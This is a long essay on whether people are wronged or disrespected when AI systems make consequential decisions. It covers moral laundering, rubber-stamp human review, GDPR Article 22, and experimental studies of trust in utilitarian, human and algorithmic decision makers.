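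Their other main case concerns Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge saw a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, although its maker had warned against using it for sentencing. Loomis may well have received the same sentence without the score, but Rubel and colleagues think he was still wronged, because the program was a trade secret and he couldn't find out how it had assessed him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score must not be the deciding factor, which makes it harder for judges to pass off their decisions as the program's.

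The health authority could easily do the same. Suppose its board knows that an agent told to count only deaths will choose screening and leave the six with nothing. The board tells the agent to count only deaths, then writes to the families that an impartial system has assessed every option. This meets all four conditions. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI in war can work as "a kind of moral car wash", letting leaders feel that violence is technically authorised and not their own doing.

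A human decision maker doesn't prevent laundering, since the business owner's consultant was human. The more direct remedy is for the board to write that it decided to stop the treatment, and why. Many of the wrongs Rubel and colleagues describe could be put right in a similar way, by explaining how a system works and by not judging people on things outside their control. None of this requires a person to make each decision, so Susienka must show that something is still missing after an institution has done all of it.

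### Approving cases in seconds

Many institutions try to meet such concerns by having someone approve what the machine proposes. Medicare's scheme, for example, requires a clinician to review each refusal. But a clinician with 400 refusals to review in an eight-hour day would have only 72 seconds for each, and she may not be taking on the moral burden of any of those decisions.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* holds that people who still make the decision, or act on a system's output, maintain respect for those affected. Susienka doubts that human sign-off is enough. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that reviewers may be reluctant to intervene and can become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for a system they only partly control. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz quote Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics,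 who said that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood."

A quick review can still be meaningful, since an experienced doctor may see in ten seconds that a request is for the wrong patient. It matters more whether the reviewer knows enough about the case to disagree, and whether she can do so without getting into trouble for falling behind. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly calls for armies to keep the speed and scale of their systems within what users can mentally handle, so that decisions about life and death are not effectively automated.

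A reviewer who never overrules the AI may leave patients worse off than having no reviewer would. The institution can truthfully tell them that a clinician looked at their case, and they will probably assume that she made a judgment of her own when she didn't. Her review then helps the institution present the AI's decision as a human one.

### Why the institution might not be enough

Anderson and Pildes's account raises a different difficulty for Susienka. If a group can hold an attitude that none of its members feels, the authority could respect the six through its rules, even if an agent applied them. It would then be unclear why any particular person has to decide.

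One answer is that the authority's attitude exists only while its members stay committed to it. Somebody has to adopt the rule, notice when it goes wrong and answer for it. This shows that people must be involved somewhere, but not that a person must decide each case. For example, few people would think a pension office insults them by letting a computer check whether they are over 65.

Applying the pension rule takes no judgment, but sentencing does. When the rules don't settle a case, as when two patients have equal claims of different kinds, whoever decides adds a reason of their own. The board can't say it has already answered for that reason, because it never considered it. Susienka's view is most convincing in these cases. An authority could accept it by letting the agent apply the rules where they settle the case and sending the rest to a named person, who would also explain the decision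 to the patient.

Her view doesn't settle what that person should choose, since a human manager could spend everything on screening as readily as a machine could. It does favour reserving money for meetings between the six and their doctors, although she would not be satisfied if someone at those meetings merely delivered the agent's verdict. It offers less to the people whom screening would save, because nobody knows who they are and so nobody can look at their particular lives and endorse a judgment about them.

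### Delay and human error

Suppose an AI agent wrongly refuses treatment to 30 of every 1,000 applicants, and a human panel wrongly refuses 50. Insisting on the panel means wrongly refusing 20 more people per 1,000, who could fairly ask what they gained by having a person make the mistake. Others might become too ill to treat while waiting for the panel to meet.

Susienka admits that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She mentions governments that turned to it to avoid delay, but worries that they will then have less reason to hire and train people. People could also give up the right to a human decision that she defends, since she wouldn't stop them from choosing an AI judge, as someone might after years of biased treatment by human judges.

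But their choice may not justify much. Sparrow discusses civilians who would rather have autonomous weapons in their area than badly trained soldiers. He calls such consent coerced, because the army that asks them to choose is the source of both dangers. Patients offered a machine today or a person in six months are in a similar but milder position if the authority could have hired more staff. Their preference is a good reason to let them have the machine, but it doesn't excuse the authority for making them wait six months to see a person.

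Sparrow has another reply to people who compare error rates, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines could behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. Sparrow answers that we can demand perfect conduct from a soldier, even though soldiers often fall short, whereas we know in advance that a machine will make a certain number of mistakes. This argument has some force, since a biased judge has broken a duty and we can tell him so. But that is little comfort to the person he sent to prison, and an institution that knows how often its staff make mistakes is also accepting a certain number of them.

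Making these decisions can also harm the people who make them. In a note to their reply, Jenkins and Purves cite an argument that armies often exploit soldiers by passing moral responsibility on to them, a problem that using machines might correct. A nurse who has to refuse patients treatment every day might feel similarly exploited. Susienka thinks people lose some of their dignity when they give up this kind of work, but those who do it may want a limit on how much they have to take on.

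Part of the conflict disappears if the agent can approve requests by itself but only a person can refuse them. If the agent would approve 800 of the 1,000 applicants, the panel reviews only the other 200. Since the panel can only overturn refusals, it can't add to the 30 wrong refusals, though it might approve some treatments it shouldn't. This works less well when the budget is fixed, as it is for the authority, because each approval leaves less for somebody else.

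### What the law guarantees

The best-known legal right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on" automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists three exceptions, for decisions that the person has consented to, that a contract makes necessary or that the law authorises. Even when an exception applies, people can sometimes ask a human to reconsider the decision. For instance, a bank whose website refuses someone a loan might let them phone an employee.

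The word "solely" leaves a large gap. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Britain has moved the other way. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a recent reform allows most solely automated decisions by default. Organisations must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. These rules do not cover decisions in which a person was meaningfully involved, and ministers can define what counts as meaningful involvement.

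These laws can get someone a human review, often after the machine has already decided. They don't set a minimum length for the review or require the reviewer to meet the person concerned, and they can't make the reviewer feel the weight of the case. The six patients might be able to use these laws, but the people whom screening would have saved could not, because the authority never makes a decision about any of them individually.

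## Whether people distrust those who decide by outcomes alone

A right to human review does little for a patient if the reviewer, like the machine, considers only expected deaths. Some hostility to machine decisions may be hostility to this way of deciding, whether a person or a machine uses it. Psychologists have tested this idea by describing people, companies and AI systems that make decisions in different ways, then asking participants how much they would trust each one.

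### A child's life or a million dollars

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what he called taboo trade-offs, in which someone exchanges a thing people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In an experiment he and four colleagues published in 2000, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for other needs, such as equipment and salaries. Others read about a tragic trade-off, which has something sacred on both sides. In that version the administrator had one liver for two dying boys. The experimenters also varied what the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

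Participants thought less of an administrator who chose to save a boy's life over money if he took a long time to decide than if he decided at once. But they thought better of him for taking a long time when he had to choose between the lives of two boys.

Johnny got his transplant whether or not the administrator hesitated, so participants were not reacting to the result. Anderson and Pildes could say that a man who has to think hard about whether a child is worth $1 million has already shown the wrong attitude towards the child. But participants may have reacted to the hesitation only because they expected him to choose the money next time. It is similarly unclear what Viscusi's mock jurors were punishing.

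The health authority mostly faces tragic trade-offs, because both screening and continued treatment save lives. Option C is an exception, because it gives up one expected life for the six patients' comfort and conversation. Few people would call that trade-off taboo, perhaps because nobody knows who would die.

### Sacrificing one to save five

Most later experiments use choices between lives. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, described two people who had answered this dilemma. One said they would push the man because it is better to save five lives than one. The other said they would not, because killing people is just wrong even if it has good consequences. Participants rated the second person more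 trustworthy.

They also trusted that person more in a trust game, in which one player gives money to a partner, the experimenters increase it, and the partner decides how much to give back. A player who misjudges the partner ends up with less money, so the game is a better test of trust than a rating with nothing at stake.

The result has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the work, which was made in 2017 and succeeded. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) has since qualified this result. A deontologist here is someone who rejects certain acts, such as killing, whatever good they would do.

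Two further findings from 2016 suggest what people may be looking for. Someone who would push the man lost less trust if they found the decision very difficult. This fits Tetlock's finding that hesitation also helped in tragic trade-offs. Participants also preferred someone who respected other people's wishes, even if that meant breaking a moral rule, to someone who kept the rule when doing so led to harm. Pizarro said in a press release on Newswise that we like people who stick to these rules because the rules stress respect for what others want, not because we admire sticklers.

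Utilitarianism differs from ordinary morality in at least two ways. Utilitarians accept instrumental harm, which means harming one person to benefit more people, as in killing one to save five. They also believe in impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, with no priority for family or friends. Someone can easily accept one without the other. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) examined them separately in *The costs of being consequentialist*, which reports four studies with 2,086 people. Participants thought that someone who put the greater good before special obligations would make a worse friend but a better political leader.

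A much larger experiment in 2021, with about 23,000 participants in 22 countries, tested this on leaders' responses to the Covid-19 pandemic. Some of the leaders' positions concerned instrumental harm, such as making people carry tracing devices to slow the virus. Others concerned impartial beneficence, such as sending medicine wherever it would do the most good instead of keeping it for the country's own citizens. Endorsing instrumental harm reduced trust in a leader and endorsing impartial beneficence increased it, both in what participants said and in how they behaved.

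Both positions put results first, so people don't distrust reasoning about results as such. Their trust seems to depend on what the reasoning is used to justify and on the job of the person doing it. A health authority is more like a political leader than a friend, and many people would want it to count strangers' lives equally. That supports option A, which spends everything on screening, over option B, which favours the authority's existing patients. But A also withdraws treatment from six people, and the pandemic study suggests that leaders lose trust for harming some people to benefit others.

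### Insurers that maximise

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, studied decisions that companies make rather than trolley problems. They suspected that people object to algorithms partly because they expect algorithms to maximise, which means using the available information to get the best result on a measure chosen in advance. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

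In Study 1, 707 people each considered one of seven decisions by a health insurer, ranging from which customers should receive advertisements to whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They rated how likely an employee and an algorithm were to weigh only measurable costs and benefits, to consider only concrete results, and to consider only data. Algorithms scored 0.83 points higher than employees on a five-point scale, and the difference was similar for all seven decisions. Employees scored slightly above the midpoint, so participants expected some of this from insurance staff too.

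Study 2 asked another 706 people to imagine that their insurer was considering replacing the employee with an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (would not switch insurer) to 5 (would switch), the average was 1.81 when the algorithm chose who received advertisements and 3.38 when it decided on medicines. People were more willing to switch if the decision touched their moral convictions, or if they thought maximising was an unacceptable way to make it. But being refused a medicine also matters far more to a customer than receiving an unwanted leaflet, which could explain much of the pattern regardless of what people think about maximising.

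Studies 3a and 3b, with 201 and 405 people, partly addressed this objection. Participants considered six choices between two groups of people, such as which group should receive coupons or which should be rescued from a flood by helicopter. They read that a person and an algorithm would be equally accurate, then rated which they preferred to make each choice, from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). In Study 3a, the average was 4.4 for the choice with the least moral content and 3.1 for the one with the most. Study 3b also measured how important each choice seemed, and moral conviction still predicted a preference for the person after Dietvorst and Bartels controlled for importance. They acknowledge that they never found a way to make a decision seem more moral while holding everything else constant.

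Study 4 is the most directly relevant to outcome-only decision makers because it varied how decisions were made separately from who made them. Participants read about an insurer that had to replace the employee who chose which medicines to cover, either with a new employee or with an algorithm. Half also read that the company would train the replacement to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes", weighing only measurable costs and benefits. Of the 1,605 people who finished, 1,500 passed both comprehension checks.

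| Who decides on medicines | Likelihood of switching insurer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 |
| Employee trained to maximise | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 |
| Algorithm trained to maximise | 3.08 |

Training raised the score by 0.56 for the employee but by only 0.17 for the algorithm, presumably because people already expected the algorithm to maximise. This cut the difference between them from 0.81 to 0.42, so roughly half of the extra objection to the algorithm disappeared once people knew that both would decide the same way.

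The other half remained. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may still expect a trained employee to consider moral rules that an algorithm would ignore. That expectation may be correct. Some people may also object to algorithms for reasons unrelated to maximising.

The larger problem is that the insurer never said what it would maximise. When an insurance company announces that it will weigh measurable costs and benefits, customers might reasonably conclude that it will pay for fewer medicines. They would then be objecting to the outcome they expect rather than to a decision maker who cares only about outcomes. Testing whether people object to consequentialism itself would require an insurer that maximised its patients' health and refused no more requests than before. Dietvorst and Bartels expect people to object even to maximising welfare, but Study 4 doesn't show that they would.

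### Advice from people and from AI

If people distrust utilitarian reasoning and expect it from machines, they might punish an AI system especially severely for using it, or they might forgive the system because they expected nothing else. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports evidence on this from four studies with 2,604 people in Britain.

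Half of the 1,008 participants in Study 1 read advice from human experts, and the other half read identically worded advice from AI systems. Each participant saw two dilemmas. In one, killing someone was the means of saving others, as when a man smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. In the other, a death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room of six patients to a room with one soldier. One adviser recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected it because killing is wrong.

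Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect.

That reversal mostly reflects whether participants agreed with the adviser. About 70% of participants themselves favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, against 42% when it was a means, and people tend to trust an adviser who agrees with them. Myers and Everett therefore controlled for how far each participant agreed with the advice. Participants then trusted the utilitarian adviser less in both kinds of dilemma, though the difference was small and agreement affected trust much more.

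Study 2, with 1,030 people, kept the dilemmas about instrumental harm, in which death was a means, and added two about impartial beneficence. In one of the new dilemmas, a woman had to choose between a planned week of volunteering to build houses and staying with her mother, who was lonely and stuck at home after an operation. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma. When Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the adviser, the distrust remained for instrumental harm but disappeared for impartial beneficence. Two-thirds of participants would have chosen the mother, or the similar option in the other dilemma, and they gave lower ratings to an adviser who disagreed.

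The paper's abstract reports a particular aversion to utilitarian advice from "human and AI alike", but the studies do not show that this aversion is stronger when the advice comes from AI than when it comes from a human.

| Study | People | Did AI lose more trust than humans for utilitarian advice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,008 | No significant difference (p = 0.059) |
| 2 | 1,030 | No significant difference (p = 0.129). With agreement controlled, humans lost more over instrumental harm (p = 0.019) |
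| 3a | 189 | Not tested |
| 3b | 377 | Not tested |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if no difference existed, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The one significant result suggests that people forgive the machine, but it appeared in only one of the two studies that could have found it, and only after the adjustment for agreement. Myers and Everett also cite an earlier experiment on self-driving cars that found no such difference. The safest reading is that people trust an AI adviser less than a person to begin with, and that the same advice lowers their trust in each by about the same amount.

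In Studies 3a and 3b, participants rated the advisers before they heard that any of them might be an AI, so their ratings did not measure trust in AI advisers. In Study 3b, one adviser always recommended killing one person to save others, and another never did. A third changed its recommendation when the number saved rose from five to 1,000, and a fourth when the killer was a woman called Julie instead of a man called James. Participants most trusted the adviser that never recommended killing, and least trusted the one swayed by Julie. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one that always recommended killing one to save others.

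The submarine dilemma resembles the health authority's choice fairly closely. After an explosion, someone can divert oxygen from one unconscious person to a level with more people. The authority would also be moving a resource from a few people to many, and it gains nothing from the six patients' deaths as such. Participants in Study 1 favoured the utilitarian choice more in this dilemma than in the other three. An authority that chose A might therefore keep more of the public's trust than the footbridge experiments suggest. However, the authority's doctors have been treating the six patients, whereas nobody on the submarine had promised to look after the unconscious person.

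### Tone, intelligence and motive

Some research suggests that people don't always hear utilitarian advice as cold. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, most of them young and well educated. Each spent about six minutes talking about stress with a chatbot that was either warm, with emojis, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave its view on a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person for the sake of others or refusing to cause it. Some of the dilemmas involved a risk of death and others didn't.

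Participants credited the chatbot with slightly more moral emotion, such as concern for others, when it accepted the sacrifice. Zhang thinks they may have interpreted this as a wish to save as many people as possible. A warm style increased these attributions when the stakes were low, but when lives were at stake, participants attributed more moral emotion to the formal chatbot, especially if it recommended the sacrifice. The same recommendation can therefore seem callous or caring depending on how an adviser presents it, which is a problem for anyone who treats trust in an adviser as evidence of its real attitude.

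People may also credit a machine with good motives merely because it is intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with 3,895 people in Britain, that tested whether people infer that a more intelligent agent is more moral. In one, 362 participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In both versions, the agent was very unintelligent until a breakthrough made it superhumanly intelligent. The text defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had, but participants still thought the breakthrough would make the agent care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. On a seven-point scale, ratings of this concern rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom barely changed.

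People trusted an AI more when they heard that it was very good at reaching its goals, but in Study 4 of the insurance research they were readier to leave an insurer whose staff would maximise measurable outcomes. One difference is that the insurer would decide "only" by weighing measurable costs and benefits, whereas nothing about OmegaAI ruled out kindness, and participants apparently assumed it was kind. If that is the explanation, people object to a decision maker for excluding certain reasons rather than for being effective. Expressive theorists would welcome this, since their norms are about which reasons count. But the two experiments used different questions and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

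People also seem to like a machine's indifference when its job is to check that a company follows ethical rules. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, described companies that gave this job to either an AI or an executive, with rules covering, for example, how suppliers treated workers. The executives' pay depended on profits. In a study about a bank, with 299 participants, the AI scored 5.24 out of 7 for acceptability and willingness to bank there, and the executive scored 4.21. Participants also thought the AI was much less likely to have ulterior motives.

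The last of these five studies compared enforcing rules with making them. 302 people rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.89 when the company had already adopted outside standards and 34.47 when the appointee had to decide what the standards should be. People were nearly neutral on average about whether an AI or a human should enforce rules, but clearly preferred a human to set them. This fits the earlier idea that the board should set the rule against abandoning patients and the agent should apply it.

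### Character, predictability or disagreement

This distrust could have several sources, only one of which is an objection to the attitude a decision shows. Disagreement with the decision is the easiest to demonstrate. It explains why participants trusted utilitarian advisers more when the death was a side effect, and why they rated them lower in the lonely mother case. But it can't explain all of the distrust, because participants still somewhat distrusted advisers who endorsed instrumental harm when Myers and Everett controlled for disagreement.

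Predictability is a more likely explanation for the distrust. You can rely on a friend who would never kill you, but if a friend would kill you for a large enough benefit, you need to know how they estimate benefits before you can rely on them. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Daniel Kahneman asks Crockett whether people like those who follow moral rules or simply those who are trustworthy, since a consequentialist might one day decide to break a rule at your expense. Crockett answers that we can't see inside other people's heads, so we have to infer their trustworthiness from their judgments.

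The evidence that people distrust utilitarians because they seem unpredictable is mixed. According to Myers and Everett, people in a 2021 experiment no longer thought worse of utilitarians once the experimenters made them seem more predictable. In Myers and Everett's own Study 3b, however, participants preferred the adviser who never recommended killing to the one who always did, though both were equally predictable. The 2016 finding about respect for people's wishes also counts against a simple version of this explanation, because someone who may break a rule when others want it broken is harder to predict than someone who never will.

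That finding, along with the one about difficult decisions, gives more support to explanations based on character or on attitude. If attitude explains the distrust, people may object to the disrespect shown by someone who would push the man off the bridge. If character explains it, the choice matters only as a sign that the person would be bad to depend on. Ratings of trust can't separate the two, because trust is always partly about what someone will do in future.

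Even if people do object to the attitude itself, they may be wrong. Anderson and Pildes would have to discount majority opinion even when it supported them. A consequentialist can explain the reaction as a habit that helps us choose friends and partners but misleads us when we judge a budget. That explanation doesn't refute the reaction, since we may well have learned to notice disrespect because noticing it is useful. The experiments therefore do little to settle the philosophical dispute.

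Institutions have a reason to care about the results anyway, since distrust, whatever its source, can keep people away from screening. But Myers and Everett warn that a developer who wants people to trust an AI adviser could make it avoid utilitarian advice even when that advice is correct. People would then trust the adviser more, even though it deserved less trust.

### An experiment that could separate them

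A better experiment would keep the choice and its results the same and vary only the reason. All participants would read that the health authority chose C. Half would read that it paid for the six patients' end-of-life care because it owed them this. The other half would read that it had forecast how many people would avoid screening if newspapers reported that it had abandoned the six, and had found the care cheaper than the bad publicity.

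Participants would first say which option they would have chosen. Some would also read that the authority had bound itself to provide the same care in every such case for the next ten years, regardless of the forecasts. Others would read that the manager responsible had a long record of kindness to patients and was following instructions on this occasion. Finally, the experimenter would ask separately whether participants would trust the manager with another decision and whether the authority had wronged the six.

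| Source of the distrust | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with the choice | The reason makes no difference, because everyone read about the same choice |
| Predictability | The reason matters, but not once the authority has bound itself |
| Character | The reason matters, but not once people know the manager's record |
| The attitude shown | People who read about the forecast still say that the authority wronged the six, even if they would trust the manager again |

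Running the same experiment with an AI agent in place of the manager would show whether people hold machines to the same standard, but it would need a large sample. Myers and Everett calculated that they needed about 1,050 people for an 80% chance of detecting effects of the size they were looking for. Detecting effects half that size takes about four times as many people, roughly 4,200, and the difference between how people judge humans and machines may be even smaller.

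Myers and Everett suggest that if people blame machines less for harsh recommendations, an AI adviser could usefully raise options that a human colleague would be afraid to mention. But a board that already wanted A could use the same leniency to avoid blame, by letting the agent propose A and then accepting it while professing regret.

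## Whether people feel disrespected by a machine's decision

When Medicare refused Keith Magnuson an injection for the third time, it bothered him that there seemed to be no person at the other end. Researchers can test how much that matters by giving people the same decision and changing only who makes it. People might see contempt in a machine's choice, as they would in a person's. They might take less offence because they see no attitude in it, or more because they wanted someone to pay attention to them and nobody did. The research, most of it from 2018 to 2022, gives some support to each possibility.

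### Nobody to plead with

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city about automated decisions for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). Each participant considered 15 invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or turned an employee down for promotion. One said sarcastically of the promotion case, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Another called the system "rude". But a third participant found it hard to say whether a decision was fair, because "You can't really make a judgement about a computer".

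The participant whose words became the paper's title was objecting to the use of statistics. A bank clerk who read the same percentage off a chart would have reduced the applicant to a number just as much. Every decision in the interviews was automated, so the interviews can't show how much of the discomfort came from a computer making the decision. Binns and colleagues also left out the standard questions about whether a decision maker treats people with dignity and respect. In early tests, people had trouble interpreting these questions, partly because they seemed to apply only to humans.

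For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The groups discussed software for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. Many participants thought AI suited clear-cut matters such as traffic fines, but not decisions that call for moral judgment. Some felt that leaving humans out devalued the person receiving the decision. A Finnish participant wanted someone to explain the decision with empathy, "not just the machine, which says 'You're bad'".

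Participants also wanted to be able to ask for an exception, which Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability. An American gave the example of a family facing huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree. Another had phoned a credit card company at eleven o'clock and again at one, and got two different answers. This is partly a wish for respect, since someone who listens to your circumstances is treating you as an individual. It is also a wish for another chance to be approved, which is unfair to customers who only phone once.

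In medical cases, many participants cared less about manners. One said that a good explanation is not much comfort "if you're already in a casket".

### The same operation, a different decider

Neither of these projects compared a machine with a person making the same decision. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) made that comparison in most of its nine studies, which recruited Americans and Canadians online. In one story, a car has hit a boy, and nobody can reach his parents. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him. Some participants read that a doctor decided to operate, and others that a computer system did. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for the doctor or the computer to make that decision.

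| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Operation that kills Jason | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operation that cures Jason | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People objected to the machine even when Jason recovered, so they weren't only reacting to a bad result. But they may have worried that the machine would choose badly next time, since one success doesn't show that it will choose well.

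To find out what people thought the machine lacked, Bigman and Gray asked participants to rate how well each decider could think and plan, and how much it could feel things such as fear or happiness. In the parole study and the fatal version of the operation, both ratings helped to account for the objection to machines. In the version where Jason recovered, only the ratings of thinking and planning helped to account for it. Making the machine seem emotional also did little to reduce the objection. A HealthComp with an expressive voice, which described itself as having feelings, scored 2.43, and one with a flat voice scored 2.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

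Many people will also accept a machine if it is clearly better. When participants chose between a doctor and a machine that were each right 75% of the time, 7% chose the machine. When the machine was right 95% of the time, 72% did. Someone who chooses the machine may still find it demeaning, much as people put up with a rude surgeon who has an excellent record. The ratings don't measure this, because participants judged who should decide, not whether the decision insulted Jason or his parents. We can think a stranger shouldn't make a decision without thinking he would show contempt by making it.

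### Good news from a machine

People might react differently when the decision is about them. Yalcin, Lim and colleagues tested this in ten studies, published in *Thumbs Up or Down*. As Yalcin told the Rotterdam School of Management, participants learned that either an algorithm or an employee had decided on their application for something like a loan or a membership, and then said what they thought of the company.

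According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*, customers were about equally unhappy whether a person or an algorithm rejected them, although managers had predicted that they would react badly to rejection by an algorithm. The difference was larger when customers were accepted. They thought less of a company when an algorithm had accepted them than when a person had.

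Yalcin and colleagues explain this by how people protect their self-esteem. We like to credit a success to our own merits, which is easier when another person has recognised them, but we can explain away a rejection whoever made it. On this account, people accepted by a machine miss the approval that a person's acceptance would have shown, but people rejected by one don't see hostility in the refusal.

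In one of the studies, a country club accepted everyone who applied. Applicants felt better about the club if a person called Sam had reviewed their application than if a robot had, but they felt about as good about it when the reviewer was an algorithm with Sam's name and a cartoon face. If the difference came from feeling recognized, a name and a cartoon face seem to be enough to produce that feeling.

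This complicates the earlier idea of letting an agent approve requests but leaving refusals to people. That arrangement puts staff where they make the least difference to how customers feel about the company, though the case for it never rested on those feelings. A country club is also a poor guide to a hospital, because someone the club turns down can decide it was snobbish and forget about it, while the health authority's six patients will die.

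### Discrimination without a bigot

If people are less inclined to see an attitude in a machine, they should be less angry when a machine does something that would show contempt if a person did it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In their main scenario, a technology company hires almost no women as software engineers because the screener rates women's applications lower than men's. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm.

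Among the 770 people analyzed in Study 2, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was. Participants saw less prejudice in the algorithm, and once Bigman and colleagues took this into account, the difference in outrage disappeared. The women lost the same jobs in both stories, so people seem to respond to the attitude behind a decision as well as its effects.

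Participants still attributed some attitude to the algorithm. Its average prejudice score was 59 out of 100, so they leaned towards agreeing with statements such as that it was sexist or disliked women. They may have meant only that it treated women worse. They may also have been thinking of the people who made it, a possibility that Study 6 tested with 783 people.

| Who discriminated | Prejudice seen (1 to 7) | Outrage (1 to 7) |
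|---|---|---|
| Human resources specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a company hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm whose makers the story doesn't describe | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from a company that treats women well | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The algorithm from the hostile company provoked as much outrage as the specialist did. This resembles the bench that nobody can sleep on, where we judge whoever ordered the bench, not the bench itself. But the makers' reputation is weak evidence about any particular decision. Software from a company run by women did the same damage, and an applicant who lost a job because of it would have little reason to be less angry.

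Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found the reverse in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought that sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the conflicting results. The effect may depend on how the researchers describe the software, or on what people have recently heard about it.

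Using an algorithm didn't clearly protect the company either. In Study 3 of Bigman and colleagues, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after learning about the discrimination. Before, it averaged 24 out of 100 if an algorithm screened the applications and 11 if a person did. Afterward, the averages were 65 and 60, a gap that could be due to chance. People objected to the algorithm from the start, and the discrimination then added less to their outrage than it did when a person was responsible.

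The company received less legal blame when the algorithm discriminated than when the specialist did. In Study 8, 225 men rated its liability for intentional discrimination at an average of 67 for the specialist and 49 for the algorithm. Some drop is reasonable, because the law they were applying requires proof of intent.

Nearly everyone in these studies was judging something that had happened to other people. In one of the extra samples, of about 1,500 people in Britain, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm rather than a person discriminated against women. Women's outrage fell by less, and the drop may have been due to chance. Bigman and colleagues hadn't planned to compare men and women, so the result needs repeating, but people threatened by a decision may care less than onlookers do about whether anyone meant to discriminate.

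Some people may prefer a machine. Bigman, Yam and colleagues point out in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* that black and low-income Americans are more likely to die from many diseases, and that algorithms may be less biased than doctors. A patient who expects a doctor to look down on him might be relieved to learn that no person is making the decision.

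### Judging machines by results

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) presented dozens of short stories to 5,904 people in the United States. Some people read about humans, and others read about machines doing the same things. The researchers summarise the result as the principle that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains this with a model in which condemnation of a machine rises with the harm it does, while condemnation of a person rises with the harm multiplied by how intentional it seems. Suppose an action scores 8 for harm. If a person did it by accident and scores 1 for intention, the product is 8. If they did it on purpose and score 9, the product is 72. For a machine, only the harm score of 8 counts in either case. This fits another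 of the book's findings, that people excuse humans for accidents more readily than they excuse machines, but judge humans more harshly when an action looks deliberate.

The principle is a tendency with exceptions. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, about a runaway train in a mine, people blamed a human for diverting the train to kill one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight effect in the same direction, which could have been chance.

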